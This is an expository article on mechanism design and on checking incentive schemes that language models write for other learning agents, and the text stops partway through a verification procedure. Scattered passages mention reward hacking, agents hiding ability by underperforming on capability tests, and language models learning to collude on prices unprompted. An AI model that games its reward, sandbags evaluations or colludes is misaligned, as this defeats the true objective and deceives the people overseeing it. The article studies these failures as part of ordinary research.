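# Verifying AI systems that design incentives for other learning agents

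## The designer, the scheme and the agents that learn from it

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested participants will bring it about. Ordinary game theory takes the rules as given and predicts how people will play. Auctions and voting systems are the usual cases of mechanism design, and for decades economists worked out their rules by hand. *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2014), which first appeared in 2002, proposed automated mechanism design, in which an optimizer takes a description of the participants and the goal and finds a mechanism for that one setting. *Automated Mechanism Design*, a March 2025 survey by Curry, Fan and colleagues, traces the approach from linear programming to neural networks.

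Computer scientists face the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Somebody has to write the reward, and a language model can now do this. In *GARDEN*, Urgun (2026) gave the model gpt-6.1-sol the source code and training records of a simulated combat game and had it write reward code for a team of fighters. On two battles the model had not seen, teams trained on its reward won 89.9% of the time on average, against 51.0% for teams trained on the game's default reward.

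In both fields the optimizer is an *incentive designer* (or "designer"), a program, neural network or language model that searches for an *incentive scheme*. A scheme is anything that changes what other agents gain or lose, such as a payment rule, a penalty, a piece of reward code or a set of tests that grades an agent's output. The people who commission the scheme have a *true objective*, which the agents never see. The agents respond to the scheme instead.

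### A problem inside a problem

The designer picks a scheme, the agents respond to it, and the designer's score depends on their response. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, write this as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\Omega}\,\mathcal{L}_{\sigma^*}(\theta;\omega)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sigma^*\in\mathrm{Eql}\big(G(\theta;\omega)\big).$$

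Here θ is whatever the designer controls, and ω is one of the situations Ω that the scheme must handle. G(θ; ω) is the game that the scheme creates, σ* is how the agents play it, and the loss L measures how badly that play serves the designer's goal. The constraint requires σ* to be an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Often the designer cannot rewrite the whole game and can only add an adjustment δ to the payoffs of a base game B, so that G = B + δ.

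In a small example, two learning agents each receive the other's finished work and choose between Check and Skip. Skip gives a reward of 1 whatever the partner does, while Check takes effort and gives −1, so without intervention each agent does better by skipping. A language model is asked for a scheme that gets the work checked. It proposes a bonus of 4 for each agent when both check, which raises each agent's reward for that outcome from −1 to 3. In each cell below, the first number is agent A's reward and the second is agent B's.

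| | B checks | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | 3, 3 | −1, 1 |
| **A skips** | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

A game can have several equilibria, and the constraint in the formula does not determine which one the agents will play. Thoma and colleagues assume they play the one with the highest entropy, which is roughly the most evenly spread pattern of play that still satisfies the constraints. They choose this equilibrium because it is unique and varies smoothly enough with θ for a neural network to train on, but nothing ensures that real agents will play it.

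Researchers who write rewards for learning agents usually use the result of training in the inner problem, rather than an equilibrium. Urgun looks for a reward program R, meaning executable code that computes the reward an agent trains on, that maximizes the average of $J_m(\pi_m^R)$ over a set of scenarios m. The policy $\pi_m^R$ is the rule for choosing actions that the agents end up with after training from scratch on R for about five million steps, and $J_m$ is their return on the task itself, without the extra reward.

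### Games and equilibria

A game consists of a set of agents, a set of actions for each, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination in which each agent, choosing independently and possibly at random, does the best it can against the others. An agent's *deviation gain* is the most it can add to its payoff by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs fixed. Before the bonus, when both agents check, each has a deviation gain of 2, because switching to Skip raises its payoff from −1 to 1. After the bonus, the same switch lowers its payoff from 3 to 1, so the deviation gain is zero and mutual checking is a Nash equilibrium. A combination in which no agent can gain more than some small ε by deviating is an ε-equilibrium.

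Two looser notions of equilibrium matter because they describe agents that have come to coordinate their behaviour. Suppose a mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution and privately tells each agent its own part. The distribution is a *correlated equilibrium* if no agent, having heard its part, would rather do something else. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the game of chicken as an example. Two drivers get 6 each if both swerve and nothing if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. The best Nash equilibrium gives the pair an expected total of 9.33. The expected total rises to 10.5 if a mediator tells both drivers to swerve half the time, and otherwise picks one at random to go straight and tells the other to swerve. Neither driver can gain by disobeying.

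A weaker condition, the *coarse correlated equilibrium*, requires only that each agent do at least as well by following the mediator as by committing to one fixed action before hearing the recommendation. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the mediator always recommends the same move to both players, choosing each move a third of the time. Both players earn zero, and a player that commits to Rock also earns zero on average, so the condition holds. But a player that hears "Rock" knows the opponent has heard it too and could win by playing Paper, so this is not a correlated equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán shows that the two notions can differ only when there are at least three actions, so they coincide in a game with two agents and two actions each, such as Check and Skip.

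Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The two looser kinds are easier to compute because finitely many linear inequalities define them. Nash equilibria are hard to find in general, and whole groups of them can appear or vanish as the designer adjusts θ, so Thoma and colleagues avoid Nash equilibrium as their inner constraint. Coarse correlated equilibrium is also relevant to anyone who trains agents, because it describes the long-run average play of no-regret learners, agents whose average payoff approaches that of their best fixed action in hindsight.

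### Private information and truthful reports

So far everyone has known every payoff, but classical mechanism design starts from the case where they don't. Each agent has private information, called its *type*, such as how much it values an item. A *mechanism* is a rule that maps the agents' reports or actions to an outcome and payments. In a direct mechanism, each agent reports a type.

The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In one of Garrido-Merchán's cases, a bidder values the item at 10 and the best rival bid is 7. An honest bid of 10 wins and leaves a surplus of 3. Bidding 12 wins at the same price, and bidding 5 loses the item. In another case, the bidder values the item at 5 and the rival still bids 7. An honest bid loses and the bidder pays nothing, while a bid of 8 wins the item at a loss of 2. Honest bidding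 is best whatever the rivals do, because a bidder's own bid determines whether they win but not the price they pay if they win.

A mechanism is *incentive compatible* when truthful reports have zero deviation gain. If this holds whatever the others report, the mechanism is *strategy-proof*. Write f for the outcome rule, t for the payments, θ_i for agent i's true type and θ̂_i for any false report. Strategy-proofness is then the requirement that

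$$u_i\big(f(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\big)-t_i(\theta_i,\theta_{-i})\ \ge\ u_i\big(f(\hat\theta_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\big)-t_i(\hat\theta_i,\theta_{-i})$$

for every agent, every true type, every lie and every set of reports θ_{−i} from the others. A weaker version, Bayesian incentive compatibility, asks only that honesty be best on average when the others are honest too. It depends on getting the distribution of types right. Strategy-proofness does not.

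Rules that look sensible can easily fail this test. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) considers a seller who values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer who values it at $100 or $20, with all four combinations equally likely. A mediator proposes to trade whenever the buyer values the object more, at the midpoint of the two reported values. A seller whose true value is $0 expects a profit of $30 from honesty and $45 from claiming $80, a deviation gain of $15. Myerson then computes the symmetric plan that allows the most trade without giving either trader a reason to lie. This plan removes the deviation gain, but the traders miss a worthwhile trade one time in twelve.

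### The revelation principle

The revelation principle narrows a designer's search for the best mechanism. Mechanisms may have any number of rounds, messages and side rules, and agents may lie in all of them. But a direct mechanism can produce any outcome that some mechanism produces in some equilibrium, with every agent reporting truthfully.

The proof, which Conitzer and Sandholm describe as adding an interface layer, starts with any mechanism and an equilibrium in which agents misreport their types. A layer added in front of the mechanism takes each agent's true type, computes the false report that the agent would have made in equilibrium, and submits it, so the outcome is unchanged. An agent has no reason to deceive the layer, because the layer already submits the report that is best for the agent. An optimizer can therefore search only truthful direct mechanisms without excluding any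 outcome that another mechanism could achieve in equilibrium. Curry and colleagues set out the resulting standard problem, which is to choose an outcome rule and a payment rule that maximize expected performance, subject to the inequality above and to a second one that guarantees no agent is worse off for taking part.

Myerson's version also covers actions. A trustworthy mediator collects confidential reports and then recommends an action to each agent. Incentive compatibility now requires both honest reporting, which is the problem of *adverse selection*, and obedience to recommendations that nobody can monitor, which is the problem of *moral hazard*.

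Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply this version to AI agents in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. In their model, an agent's type includes its goals and abilities, and its "report" can be its score on a capability test. An agent can hide ability by underperforming but cannot fake skill it lacks. The scheme must also deter double deviations, in which an agent first pretends to be weak and then disobeys the instructions meant for weak agents. They prove a revelation principle for one such agent and for several.

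The principle has conditions, such as confidentiality, that an implementation can easily fail to meet. In Myerson's repaired plan, a seller who learns that the buyer is eager before making its own report can raise its expected profit from $50 to about $67 by lying. The principle guarantees that truthful play is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, but there may be other equilibria.

### Where rewards stop behaving like mechanisms

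Garrido-Merchán argues that writing a reward for one agent is a mechanism design problem. The designer commits to a reward function meant to induce the right policy, and the agent responds with the policy that is best for it under that reward. With several agents, an equilibrium replaces the best policy. Most of the vocabulary of mechanism design carries over to reward design, though each pair of corresponding terms matches imperfectly.

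| Mechanism design | Reinforcement learning | Weak point of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Reward function plus the rules of the environment | The designer often controls only the reward |
| Type report | An agent's claim about its ability or preferences | Many training environments collect no reports |
| Payment | Added reward | A larger reward need not cost anybody money |
| Equilibrium | Policies at the end of training | Training can end somewhere else |
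| Incentive compatibility | Reward hacking does not pay | An agent can follow a faulty reward perfectly |

*Reward hacking*, in the last row, means scoring highly on the reward given while failing the true objective. Garrido-Merchán equates it with a failure of incentive compatibility, but elsewhere in the same monograph describes the hacking agent as doing its job under a badly written commitment. The second description is better because an agent that maximizes a faulty reward has no deviation gain, so a check for profitable deviations will pass it.

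Reward writers also tend to face hidden actions, whereas auction designers face hidden types. The agents in Urgun's combat game move and shoot but report nothing, so incentive compatibility requires only obedience, not honesty. The revelation principle simplifies design by limiting the search to truthful reports, which helps little when agents make no reports. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) recommends better monitoring or feedback on outcomes for hidden actions, and stronger screening for hidden types.

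A reward writer usually cannot change what the agents can do. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026), a language model wrote bonuses for two simulated cooks. Each cook received the shared task reward plus a scaled bonus of its own, while the kitchen and the available moves stayed the same. The closest classical work is *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011), which studies an outside party that cannot alter a game, forbid an action or fine anyone, and can only promise non-negative payments for observed outcomes. In its example, two agents choose between a fast and a slow service provider and get in each other's way if they choose the same one. The outside party promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both pick the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both pick the slow one. Fast is now best for agent 1 and slow is best for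 agent 2, whatever the other does, so they choose different providers and the outside party pays nothing.

In finite games where every agent has at least two actions, the cheapest way to secure a chosen combination z of actions costs

$$k(z)=\sum_i \max_{x_i}\big(U_i(x_i,z_{-i})-U_i(z_i,z_{-i})\big),$$

which is the sum of the agents' deviation gains at z in the original game. The result needs only the assumption that agents avoid an action when another is never worse and sometimes better. It does need the outside party to see what the agents actually did, and a reward program often sees only a proxy for that. Money also disciplines this party in a way that it does not discipline a reward writer. Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards for AI agents can be free and unbounded.

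Game theory and reinforcement learning differ most in how they treat the way agents arrive at their behaviour. Game theorists treat an equilibrium as a consistency condition that agents may never reach, while reinforcement learning researchers treat it as a target that an algorithm should reach. In environments that unfold over many steps, the agents' payoffs have no explicit formula, so *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (2025) treats the search for a profitable deviation as a separate training problem. A check of this kind can miss any deviation that its training fails to find.

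*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), on reputation penalties in online marketplaces, notes that a language model agent reacts to the wording of its prompt, so a rule tuned against a perfectly rational adversary may not change its behaviour. Learning can also produce joint behaviour that nobody planned. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) surveys work in which language models come to set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Classical protections against coalitions do not cover this case, because the collusion arises from learning, without communication between the agents.

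### Five claims behind the word "verified"

A developer who calls a scheme verified may mean that the code does what its specification says, that no agent gains by deviating, that every equilibrium is acceptable, that the actual learners reach such an equilibrium, or that the specification matches the true objective. Evidence for one of these claims rarely supports the next.

For the checking bonus, the specification is "pay 4 to each agent when both check, otherwise nothing", and a tester can verify the code by running it on all four pairs of actions. Current filters often test less than this. Urgun and Gungor admit a reward program to training if it accepts and returns the right kinds of data, gives the same output for the same input, keeps its rewards within bounds and tolerates missing fields. Urgun's later system tests whether the program has the right interface, uses only permitted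 dependencies and finishes running. A program that paid the bonus for skipping could pass both filters.

Correct code does not show whether an agent gains by deviating, because that depends on the payoffs. In the table above, an agent that switches to Skip when both are checking lowers its payoff by 2, so mutual checking is an equilibrium. This does not show that every equilibrium is acceptable, and the game has a second one in which both agents skip. Bergemann and colleagues aim only for a scheme in which the desired behaviour is *an* equilibrium. They leave the stricter requirement, that every equilibrium be acceptable, to later work, and expect that it could help deter collusion.

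Only training, or a theorem about a particular learning rule, can show that the actual learners reach that outcome. Reward-writing systems focus on this question. Urgun and Gungor train a new pair of cooks on every admitted program and rank the programs by task return, excluding the bonuses. This is a sound way to compare programs, but it provides evidence about only one learning algorithm under one training budget, and it doesn't measure how much any agent could gain by deviating. Urgun ran each design-stage assessment with a single random seed and states that good results in the development scenarios don't guarantee good results in new ones.

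The specification can fail to match the true objective even when everything else holds. The bonus rewards the action Check, so an agent can earn it by opening its partner's file and approving it unread, even if the people in charge want fewer errors in the finished work. Urgun and Gungor argue that selecting on task return reduces the risk of reward hacking, and it does so to the extent that the task return measures what people want. The two nearly coincide in a cooking simulation, where the task is to deliver dishes and the return counts deliveries, but careful readings are much harder to count.

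## Choosing what the designer may search over

Someone has to decide which schemes count as candidates before an optimizer can search for one. For the two agents choosing between Check and Skip, the candidates could be values of a single number, the bonus b that each agent receives when both check. Mutual checking is then an equilibrium exactly when −1 + b ≥ 1, so a verifier can accept any b of at least 2 without running anything. The candidates could also be all payment tables over the four pairs of actions, which leaves a few inequalities to check. But if the designer may submit any program that reads the agents' work and returns a number, nobody can write down a complete list of inequalities. The choice of search space therefore determines both how hard it is to find a good scheme and how hard it is to check one, and these can differ greatly.

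### The finite problem as a linear program

In the simplest classical setting there are finitely many types and outcomes, and the designer knows how likely each combination of types is. A mechanism is then a table with one row for each combination of reports θ. The row lists the probability p(o | θ) of each outcome o and the payment t_i(θ) that each agent i makes. Write π(θ) for the probability of the types θ, u_i(o, θ_i) for the value of outcome o to agent i, and g(θ, o) for its value to the designer. The best strategy-proof table solves

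$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{p,\,t}\quad & \sum_{\theta}\pi(\theta)\sum_{o}p(o\mid\theta)\,g(\theta,o)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_o p(o\mid\theta)=1,\quad p(o\mid\theta)\ge 0,\\
& \sum_o p(o\mid\theta)\,u_i(o,\theta_i)-t_i(\theta)\ \ge\ \sum_o p(o\mid\hat\theta_i,\theta_{-i})\,u_i(o,\theta_i)-t_i(\hat\theta_i,\theta_{-i}),\\
& \sum_o p(o\mid\theta)\,u_i(o,\theta_i)-t_i(\theta)\ \ge\ 0,
\end{aligned}
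$$

for every agent i, every combination of types θ and every lie θ̂_i. The long inequality is the incentive constraint, and the one below it is the participation constraint, which ensures that no honest agent would have done better by staying out. Only p and t are unknown, and the program never multiplies one unknown by another. That makes it a *linear program*, which standard software solves in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the program's size. A seller who wants revenue adds the payments to the objective, and a designer who cannot charge anybody sets them to zero. For Bayesian incentive compatibility, each constraint averages over the other agents' types.

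In *Searching for Stable Mechanisms*, Blumberg and shelat (2004) solve the Bayesian version for a divorcing couple and an arbitrator who must allocate a painting without payments. Each spouse cares little about the painting with probability 0.8 and a lot with probability 0.2. Owning it is worth 2 to a spouse who cares little and 100 to one who cares a lot. Joint ownership is worth half as much, and burning the painting is worth −10 to each spouse. In the solver's mechanism, a spouse who alone claims to care a lot gets the painting. If both claim to care little, the arbitrator picks the husband, the wife or joint ownership with equal probability. If both claim to care a lot, the arbitrator picks each of those three outcomes with probability 2/11 and burns the painting with probability 5/11.

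The threat of burning only just deters exaggeration. A husband who cares little expects 0.8 from honesty. If he exaggerates, he gains 2 when his wife cares little and loses 4 on average when she cares a lot, so he again expects 0.8. If the arbitrator had misjudged the odds and each spouse really cared little with probability 0.9, he would expect 1.4 from lying and 0.9 from honesty under the same table. Solutions of linear programs usually meet some constraints with no slack, as here. To fix this, Blumberg and shelat require honesty to beat every lie by a margin ε. With ε = 0.1, the arbitrator burns the painting slightly more often, and each spouse's expected payoff falls from about 17.55 to 17.41. A verifier should ask for such a margin, because for this small loss the scheme tolerates small errors in its inputs.

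The program grows quickly with the number of agents. With n agents that each have k possible types, the table has kⁿ rows. In each row, each agent can misreport its type in k − 1 ways, so strategy-proofness requires n(k − 1)kⁿ inequalities. With ten types per agent, that is 1,800 inequalities for two agents (Conitzer and Sandholm's formula gives 2,000 because it also compares each type with itself) and 9 × 10¹¹ for ten agents. The Bayesian version requires only nk(k − 1) inequalities, or 900 for ten agents, but each one averages over a billion combinations of the other agents' types.

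The program needs fewer constraints when some lies are known to be impossible. Bergemann and colleagues assume that agents can hide ability but not fake it. If that holds and types are ranked by ability alone, the program needs constraints only against imitating weaker types, which halves the number of constraints. This saving depends on the capability test, because if an agent finds a way to fake a high score, none of the remaining constraints covers that lie.

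### Why randomization makes the search easier

Linear programming works here because each probability can take any value between 0 and 1. A deterministic mechanism picks one outcome per row, so every p(o | θ) has to be exactly 0 or 1. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best deterministic mechanism without payments is *NP-complete*, even with two agents and with total welfare as the goal. Proposed solutions to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one, and such a method for any NP-complete problem would solve them all. The result holds for both strategy-proofness and the Bayesian version. If the mechanism may randomize, both problems become linear programs that can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of agents.

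Their proof that finding the best strategy-proof mechanism is hard starts from a known NP-complete problem: deciding whether a network of points, some joined by lines, contains K points with no two joined. In the corresponding design problem, each agent's type is one of the points. When both agents report the same point, the mechanism chooses between a good outcome, worth 2 to each, and a poor one, worth 1 to each. When they report two joined points, one agent must get a huge prize and the other gets 1. The agent getting 1 could instead report the same point as the other agent, and would get 2 if the outcome there is good. To prevent this, the mechanism must choose the poor outcome for at least one of any two joined points. The best truthful mechanism therefore has good outcomes at as many points as possible with no two joined, so finding it solves the original problem.

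If a fair coin flip decides which agent gets the prize, both agents expect far more than 2 from honesty, so the conflict disappears and every point can have the good outcome. The problem was hard because the designer had to favour one agent outright many times, in a network where each choice restricts others.

Randomization can also improve the result. In another of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, the best deterministic mechanism achieves an expected welfare of 5. For one of agent 1's types, a 50% chance of its favourite outcome is just enough to make it report truthfully. A randomized mechanism can choose an outcome that agent 2 values highly the other half of the time, which raises expected welfare to 5.5.

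Reward designers avoid part of this problem because rewards are already continuous. In a small game with known payoffs, the conditions that make a chosen combination of actions an equilibrium are linear in the added payments, as with b above. The designer still faces whole-number choices when deciding, for example, which agent gets a task or which of several tests to run. Randomness inside a reward program can also cause practical problems. For instance, Urgun and Gungor's filter requires the same output for the same input, so a program that draws its bonus at random would fail it. Using the average bonus instead avoids this and makes no difference to an agent that maximizes expected reward.

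NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Blumberg and shelat point out that without randomization their problem becomes a mixed-integer program, which solvers can still handle, though less efficiently.

### The budget-balanced case

Payments make some deterministic problems easy. If the designer wants the outcome with the highest total value and does not mind where the money goes, it can use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which chooses that outcome from the reports and charges each agent the loss its presence causes the others. The second-price auction is a special case. The payments generally don't cancel out, so money leaves the group. A designer that counts this as a loss can require the payments in every row to sum to zero, which adds only the linear constraint Σ_i t_i(θ) = 0.

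In *Open problem*, Conitzer (2026) asks whether a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the best deterministic mechanism under this constraint. The question dates from a 2015 programme at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing and is no longer open. Conitzer reports in the blog post *Even more on AI and math* that the computer scientist Ryan O'Donnell gave the question to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and suggested that it first try to prove the problem NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP). The model produced a proof on the first try after nearly an hour. Conitzer had made only partial progress with the same model, as described in *More on AI and math*.

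The model's proof was more than seven pages long, and Conitzer found it so hard to follow that writing a new one seemed easier. The new proof takes two pages and establishes a slightly stronger result, but it leaves several variants of the problem unresolved. The budget-balanced problem is a linear program again when randomization is allowed.

Extra requirements can also rule out every solution. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* states the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem for one buyer and one seller whose private values come from overlapping ranges. No mechanism for them is at once Bayesian incentive compatible, voluntary, budget-balanced and certain to produce every worthwhile trade. If a specification demands all four, no designer, however good, can satisfy it.

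### When the table is too large to write down

So far the input has been about as long as the table. In an auction of many items, the input can be short even though the table is enormous. *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (2026) studies the case in which every bidder's value for every item is drawn independently from the same distribution, and proves that constructing the optimal auction is #P-hard. Problems in #P involve counting the solutions to a puzzle, which is at least as hard as determining whether it has one. The proof encodes the problem of counting the subsets of a list of whole numbers that add up to a given target.

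Writing the auction as compact code instead of a table does not avoid the difficulty, because of how this result defines hardness. It supposes a black box that takes one set of reports and returns the probabilities and payments of an optimal auction for those reports. Anyone with such a box could solve every #P problem in polynomial time. The difficulty therefore remains whatever form the designer's output takes, as long as somebody can run it efficiently.

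When one bidder's value depends on what the others know, as with drilling rights, finding an efficient allocation rule can be computationally hard even with few bidders. *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence* (2026) shows that deciding whether a perfectly efficient deterministic rule exists is NP-hard with four bidders. Even when one exists, no polynomial-time algorithm can always compute, one set of reports at a time, the allocations of a deterministic rule that comes within a fixed factor of perfect efficiency, unless P = NP.

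*The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (2026) measures communication instead of computing time. It studies mechanisms that pick at random among strategy-proof rules, for two bidders whose valuations are weighted matroid rank functions, a well-behaved class. If such a mechanism never leaves a bidder worse off for taking part and never pays bidders, it needs an exponential amount of communication to reach 99.99% of the best possible welfare.

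These limits apply to a language model as much as to any other designer. A claim that it has found the optimal scheme in such a setting should be supported by some special structure that makes the instance easy. Otherwise it makes more sense to check whether the scheme is incentive compatible and how it compares with known alternatives.

### Searching within a family of mechanisms

Most practical searches avoid the full table, partly because real types, such as an amount of money, are continuous, and a linear program can only work on a grid. Curry and colleagues note that the grid grows exponentially with the number of items, even when bidders add up their values for separate items. The solution also covers only the grid points. Rounding a real report to the nearest point introduces violations of incentive compatibility, so checking every inequality on the grid does not verify the mechanism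 that people will use. In the Bayesian setting, known methods can repair such violations with a bounded loss of revenue or welfare.

A family that is truthful by construction avoids this problem. The best-known one consists of the *affine maximizers*, which choose the outcome

$$f(\theta)\in\arg\max_x\Big(\sum_i k_i\,v_i(x,\theta_i)+C(x)\Big),$$

where v_i is agent i's value for outcome x, k_i is a weight on that agent, and C(x) is a bonus or handicap for the outcome. VCG is the case with equal weights and no bonuses. Payments of the VCG kind make each agent's payoff rise and fall with the same weighted sum that the mechanism maximizes, so no agent can gain by distorting it. This holds for all positive weights and all bonuses. The designer can adjust those numbers freely, by any method, and the verifier only has to confirm that the code finds the true maximum and applies the payment formula.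 An approximate maximum is not enough, because an agent might then lie to steer the code to a better one.

Roberts' theorem shows that if there are at least three outcomes, all attainable, and no limits on how agents might value them, every strategy-proof rule is an affine maximizer, so this restriction excludes none of them. In practice, agents' possible values are nearly always limited. Curry and colleagues observe that the theorem would apply to an auction only if bidders might place unbounded positive or negative values on the items their rivals receive. Otherwise, better strategy-proof mechanisms may exist outside the affine maximizer family.

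Restricting the family of mechanisms also helps when the designer has only samples of past types. Learning theory can bound the gap between a mechanism's performance on the sample and its performance in the population, and the bounds are tighter for simpler families. For affine maximizers, these bounds concern only revenue or welfare, since their strategy-proofness doesn't depend on the data.

Other searches drop the requirement that mechanisms be truthful. The revelation principle justifies considering only truthful mechanisms, but it assumes that the designer can choose any of them. A designer who can adjust only the settings of an existing system, such as a tax rate, may not have that freedom. Vorobeychik, Reeves and Wellman (2012), in *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, show that requiring truthfulness can then make the outcome less equal.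 In their example, two people share something that only one can keep. Both bid, and the higher bidder keeps it and pays the other h times the winning bid plus k times the losing bid. When values are uniform between 0 and 1, the only truthful rule in this family is h = 1/3, k = 0, and it leaves the winner better off than the loser by 2/9 on average. With h = 0 and k = 1, each person in equilibrium bids a third of their true value plus 1/6, and the average gap is only 1/9.

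Their procedure found this rule without being given the formula for the equilibrium. It proposes values of h and k, estimates how people would play under them, scores the result and repeats. The proposals come from simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum. To estimate play, the procedure repeatedly computes each side's best response to the other until the bids settle. The systems in which language models write rewards use much the same loop, except that the model makes the proposals and a training run replaces the equilibrium solver.

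Giving the designer more freedom in what it searches over weakens what a verifier can conclude. The best-response method does not always converge, and in *Automated Mechanism Design in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, Vorobeychik and Reeves (2007) discard any candidate for which it does not. This is the most cautious of the options they consider, but it can discard good schemes. When the method does converge, it finds one equilibrium, and the candidate's score applies only to that equilibrium.

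With infinitely many types, the procedure cannot test constraints for every type either, so it tests a random sample of them. If every sampled type passes, log α / log(1 − p) − 1 samples are enough to conclude, with confidence 1 − α, that the constraint fails for at most a share p of types. The formula assumes that every failure rate was equally likely before the test. Vorobeychik and Reeves tested the participation constraint on 50 sampled types, which gave 95% confidence that it held for at least 94% of types, within a small tolerance. Lowering the bound on failures to 0.1% at the same confidence would take about 3,000 samples.

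Such a test bounds how often a constraint fails but not how badly. Vorobeychik and colleagues conjecture that failures on a small set of types rarely matter in practice, and their auction results support this. The conjecture is less reassuring for agents trained on a reward, because training pushes them towards situations that yield high reward, including those that were rare in the test sample.

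### Finding a scheme and checking one

Checking an existing scheme can be much easier than finding the best one, which is the problem the hardness results above concern. Given a complete table, a short program can test every incentive constraint and compute the expected objective in time polynomial in the table's size, a fact that Conitzer and Sandholm's proof of NP-completeness relies on. For two agents with ten types each, testing the constraints takes 1,800 comparisons. A verifier can therefore accept a table from an untrusted designer, such as a language model, without knowing how the designer found it.

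Optimality is harder to check than truthfulness. For a linear program, the designer can supply a solution to the *dual* program, which consists of weights on the constraints that together prove no permitted mechanism scores higher. For deterministic mechanisms, no one expects a general method to give comparably short proofs. A verifier can confirm that a deterministic table is truthful and reaches a stated goal, but usually has to trust that no better one exists.

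Sometimes the designer supplies only the rule for outcomes and leaves the payments open. Fix the other agents' reports, and let v(a, x) be the value of outcome x to an agent of type a. Honesty then requires

$$t(a)-t(b)\ \le\ v(a,f(a))-v(a,f(b))$$

for every true type a and every lie b. Treat the types as towns and the right-hand side as the length of a road from b to a. Suitable payments exist exactly when no round trip has negative total length, and a shortest-path algorithm will find them. Suppose a rule gives an item to a bidder who values it at 2 and refuses it to one who values it at 5. The round trip between those two types has length 2 − 5 = −3, so no payments can make the rule truthful.

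*Socially efficient mechanism on the minimum budget* (2024) uses a reduction of this kind to find the cheapest payments that support an efficient outcome. In its experiments, these payments cost strictly less than VCG's on a wide class of instances. The no-negative-round-trips condition is called cyclic monotonicity. Bergemann and colleagues use a nested version of it to characterize what a scheme can achieve in their model.

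When the scheme is arbitrary code, however, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the mechanism it implements is truthful. Given any program Q, one can build an auction for whole-number bids that first runs Q for as many steps as the highest bid. The winner pays their own bid if Q has finished by then, and the second-highest bid otherwise. The auction always terminates. If Q never finishes, this is an ordinary second-price auction and honest bidding is best. If Q does finish, a bidder with a high enough value can gain by bidding below that value. An algorithm that decided truthfulness would therefore solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program ever finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

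The undecidability argument applies only if bids have no upper limit. If bids and running time are capped, a verifier can run the code on every combination of bids, which amounts to checking a table, though perhaps one with 10¹⁰ rows. Undecidability also doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program. *EconCSLib* (2026) is a library for writing results from economics and computation in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A person or an AI system still has to find the proof for each mechanism, and the code that runs has to match the mechanism in the proof.

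### What each representation allows a verifier to check

The form in which the designer delivers a scheme largely determines which of these methods apply.

| Form of the scheme | What a verifier can establish | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit table | Every incentive and participation constraint, exactly | The size of the table, and types that fall between its rows |
| Decision tree that branches on reports | Constraints over whole ranges of types, by comparing pairs of branches | The number of pairs in a large tree |
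| Menu of outcomes and prices for each agent | That an agent's own report cannot change its prices, and that it receives its best option | Whether the agents' choices fit together, so that no item sells twice |
| Affine maximizer | That the code finds the exact maximum and charges the right payments | Exact maximization over many outcomes |
| Restricted code, with bounded loops and declared inputs | That it terminates, what it can read and, for small inputs, its result in every case | The number of cases |
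| Neural network | The largest deviation gain that a search can find | A proved bound over all types |

The designer can search over programs even if the final scheme is a simple table of payments. A language model asked for a checking bonus might write a long program with conditions that nobody anticipated. If payments are supposed to depend only on whether each agent checked or skipped, the verifier can run the program once on each of the four pairs of actions and replace it with a table of the resulting payments to each agent. The verifier can then use two subtractions to determine whether mutual checking is an equilibrium.

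## Checking and proving properties of readable mechanisms

The payment table for Check and Skip has four rows, so a verifier can go through all of them. A rule that accepts any number as a report would need infinitely many rows, but it may still fit into a formula, a decision tree or a few lines of code. A verifier can then reason about whole ranges of reports at once. How much the verifier can establish depends on how restricted the rule's language is, since no algorithm can decide truthfulness for arbitrary code.

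### Checking a decision tree

*Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (Brânzei and Procaccia, 2014) shows how to verify that a mechanism is truthful in facility location. Each of n agents has a private location on a line and reports a location to the mechanism. The mechanism then places one facility, such as a bus stop, and each agent's cost is its distance from the facility. There are no payments. The mechanism is a decision tree, in which a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is agent 1's report at least as large as agent 2's?", leads to a *leaf*. Each leaf holds a formula for the facility's position, which must be a weighted average of the reports with fixed weights.

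The verifier looks for a profitable lie in five steps.

1. For each leaf, collect the comparisons on the path that leads to it. These inequalities describe exactly which reports reach the leaf.
2. Pick an agent k, a leaf L for the honest reports, and a leaf L′ for the reports after k lies. L and L′ may be the same leaf.
3. Treat all the true locations and k's false report as unknowns. Require the honest reports to satisfy the inequalities for L and the altered reports to satisfy those for L′. Also require the lie to bring the facility closer to k's true location by at least 1.
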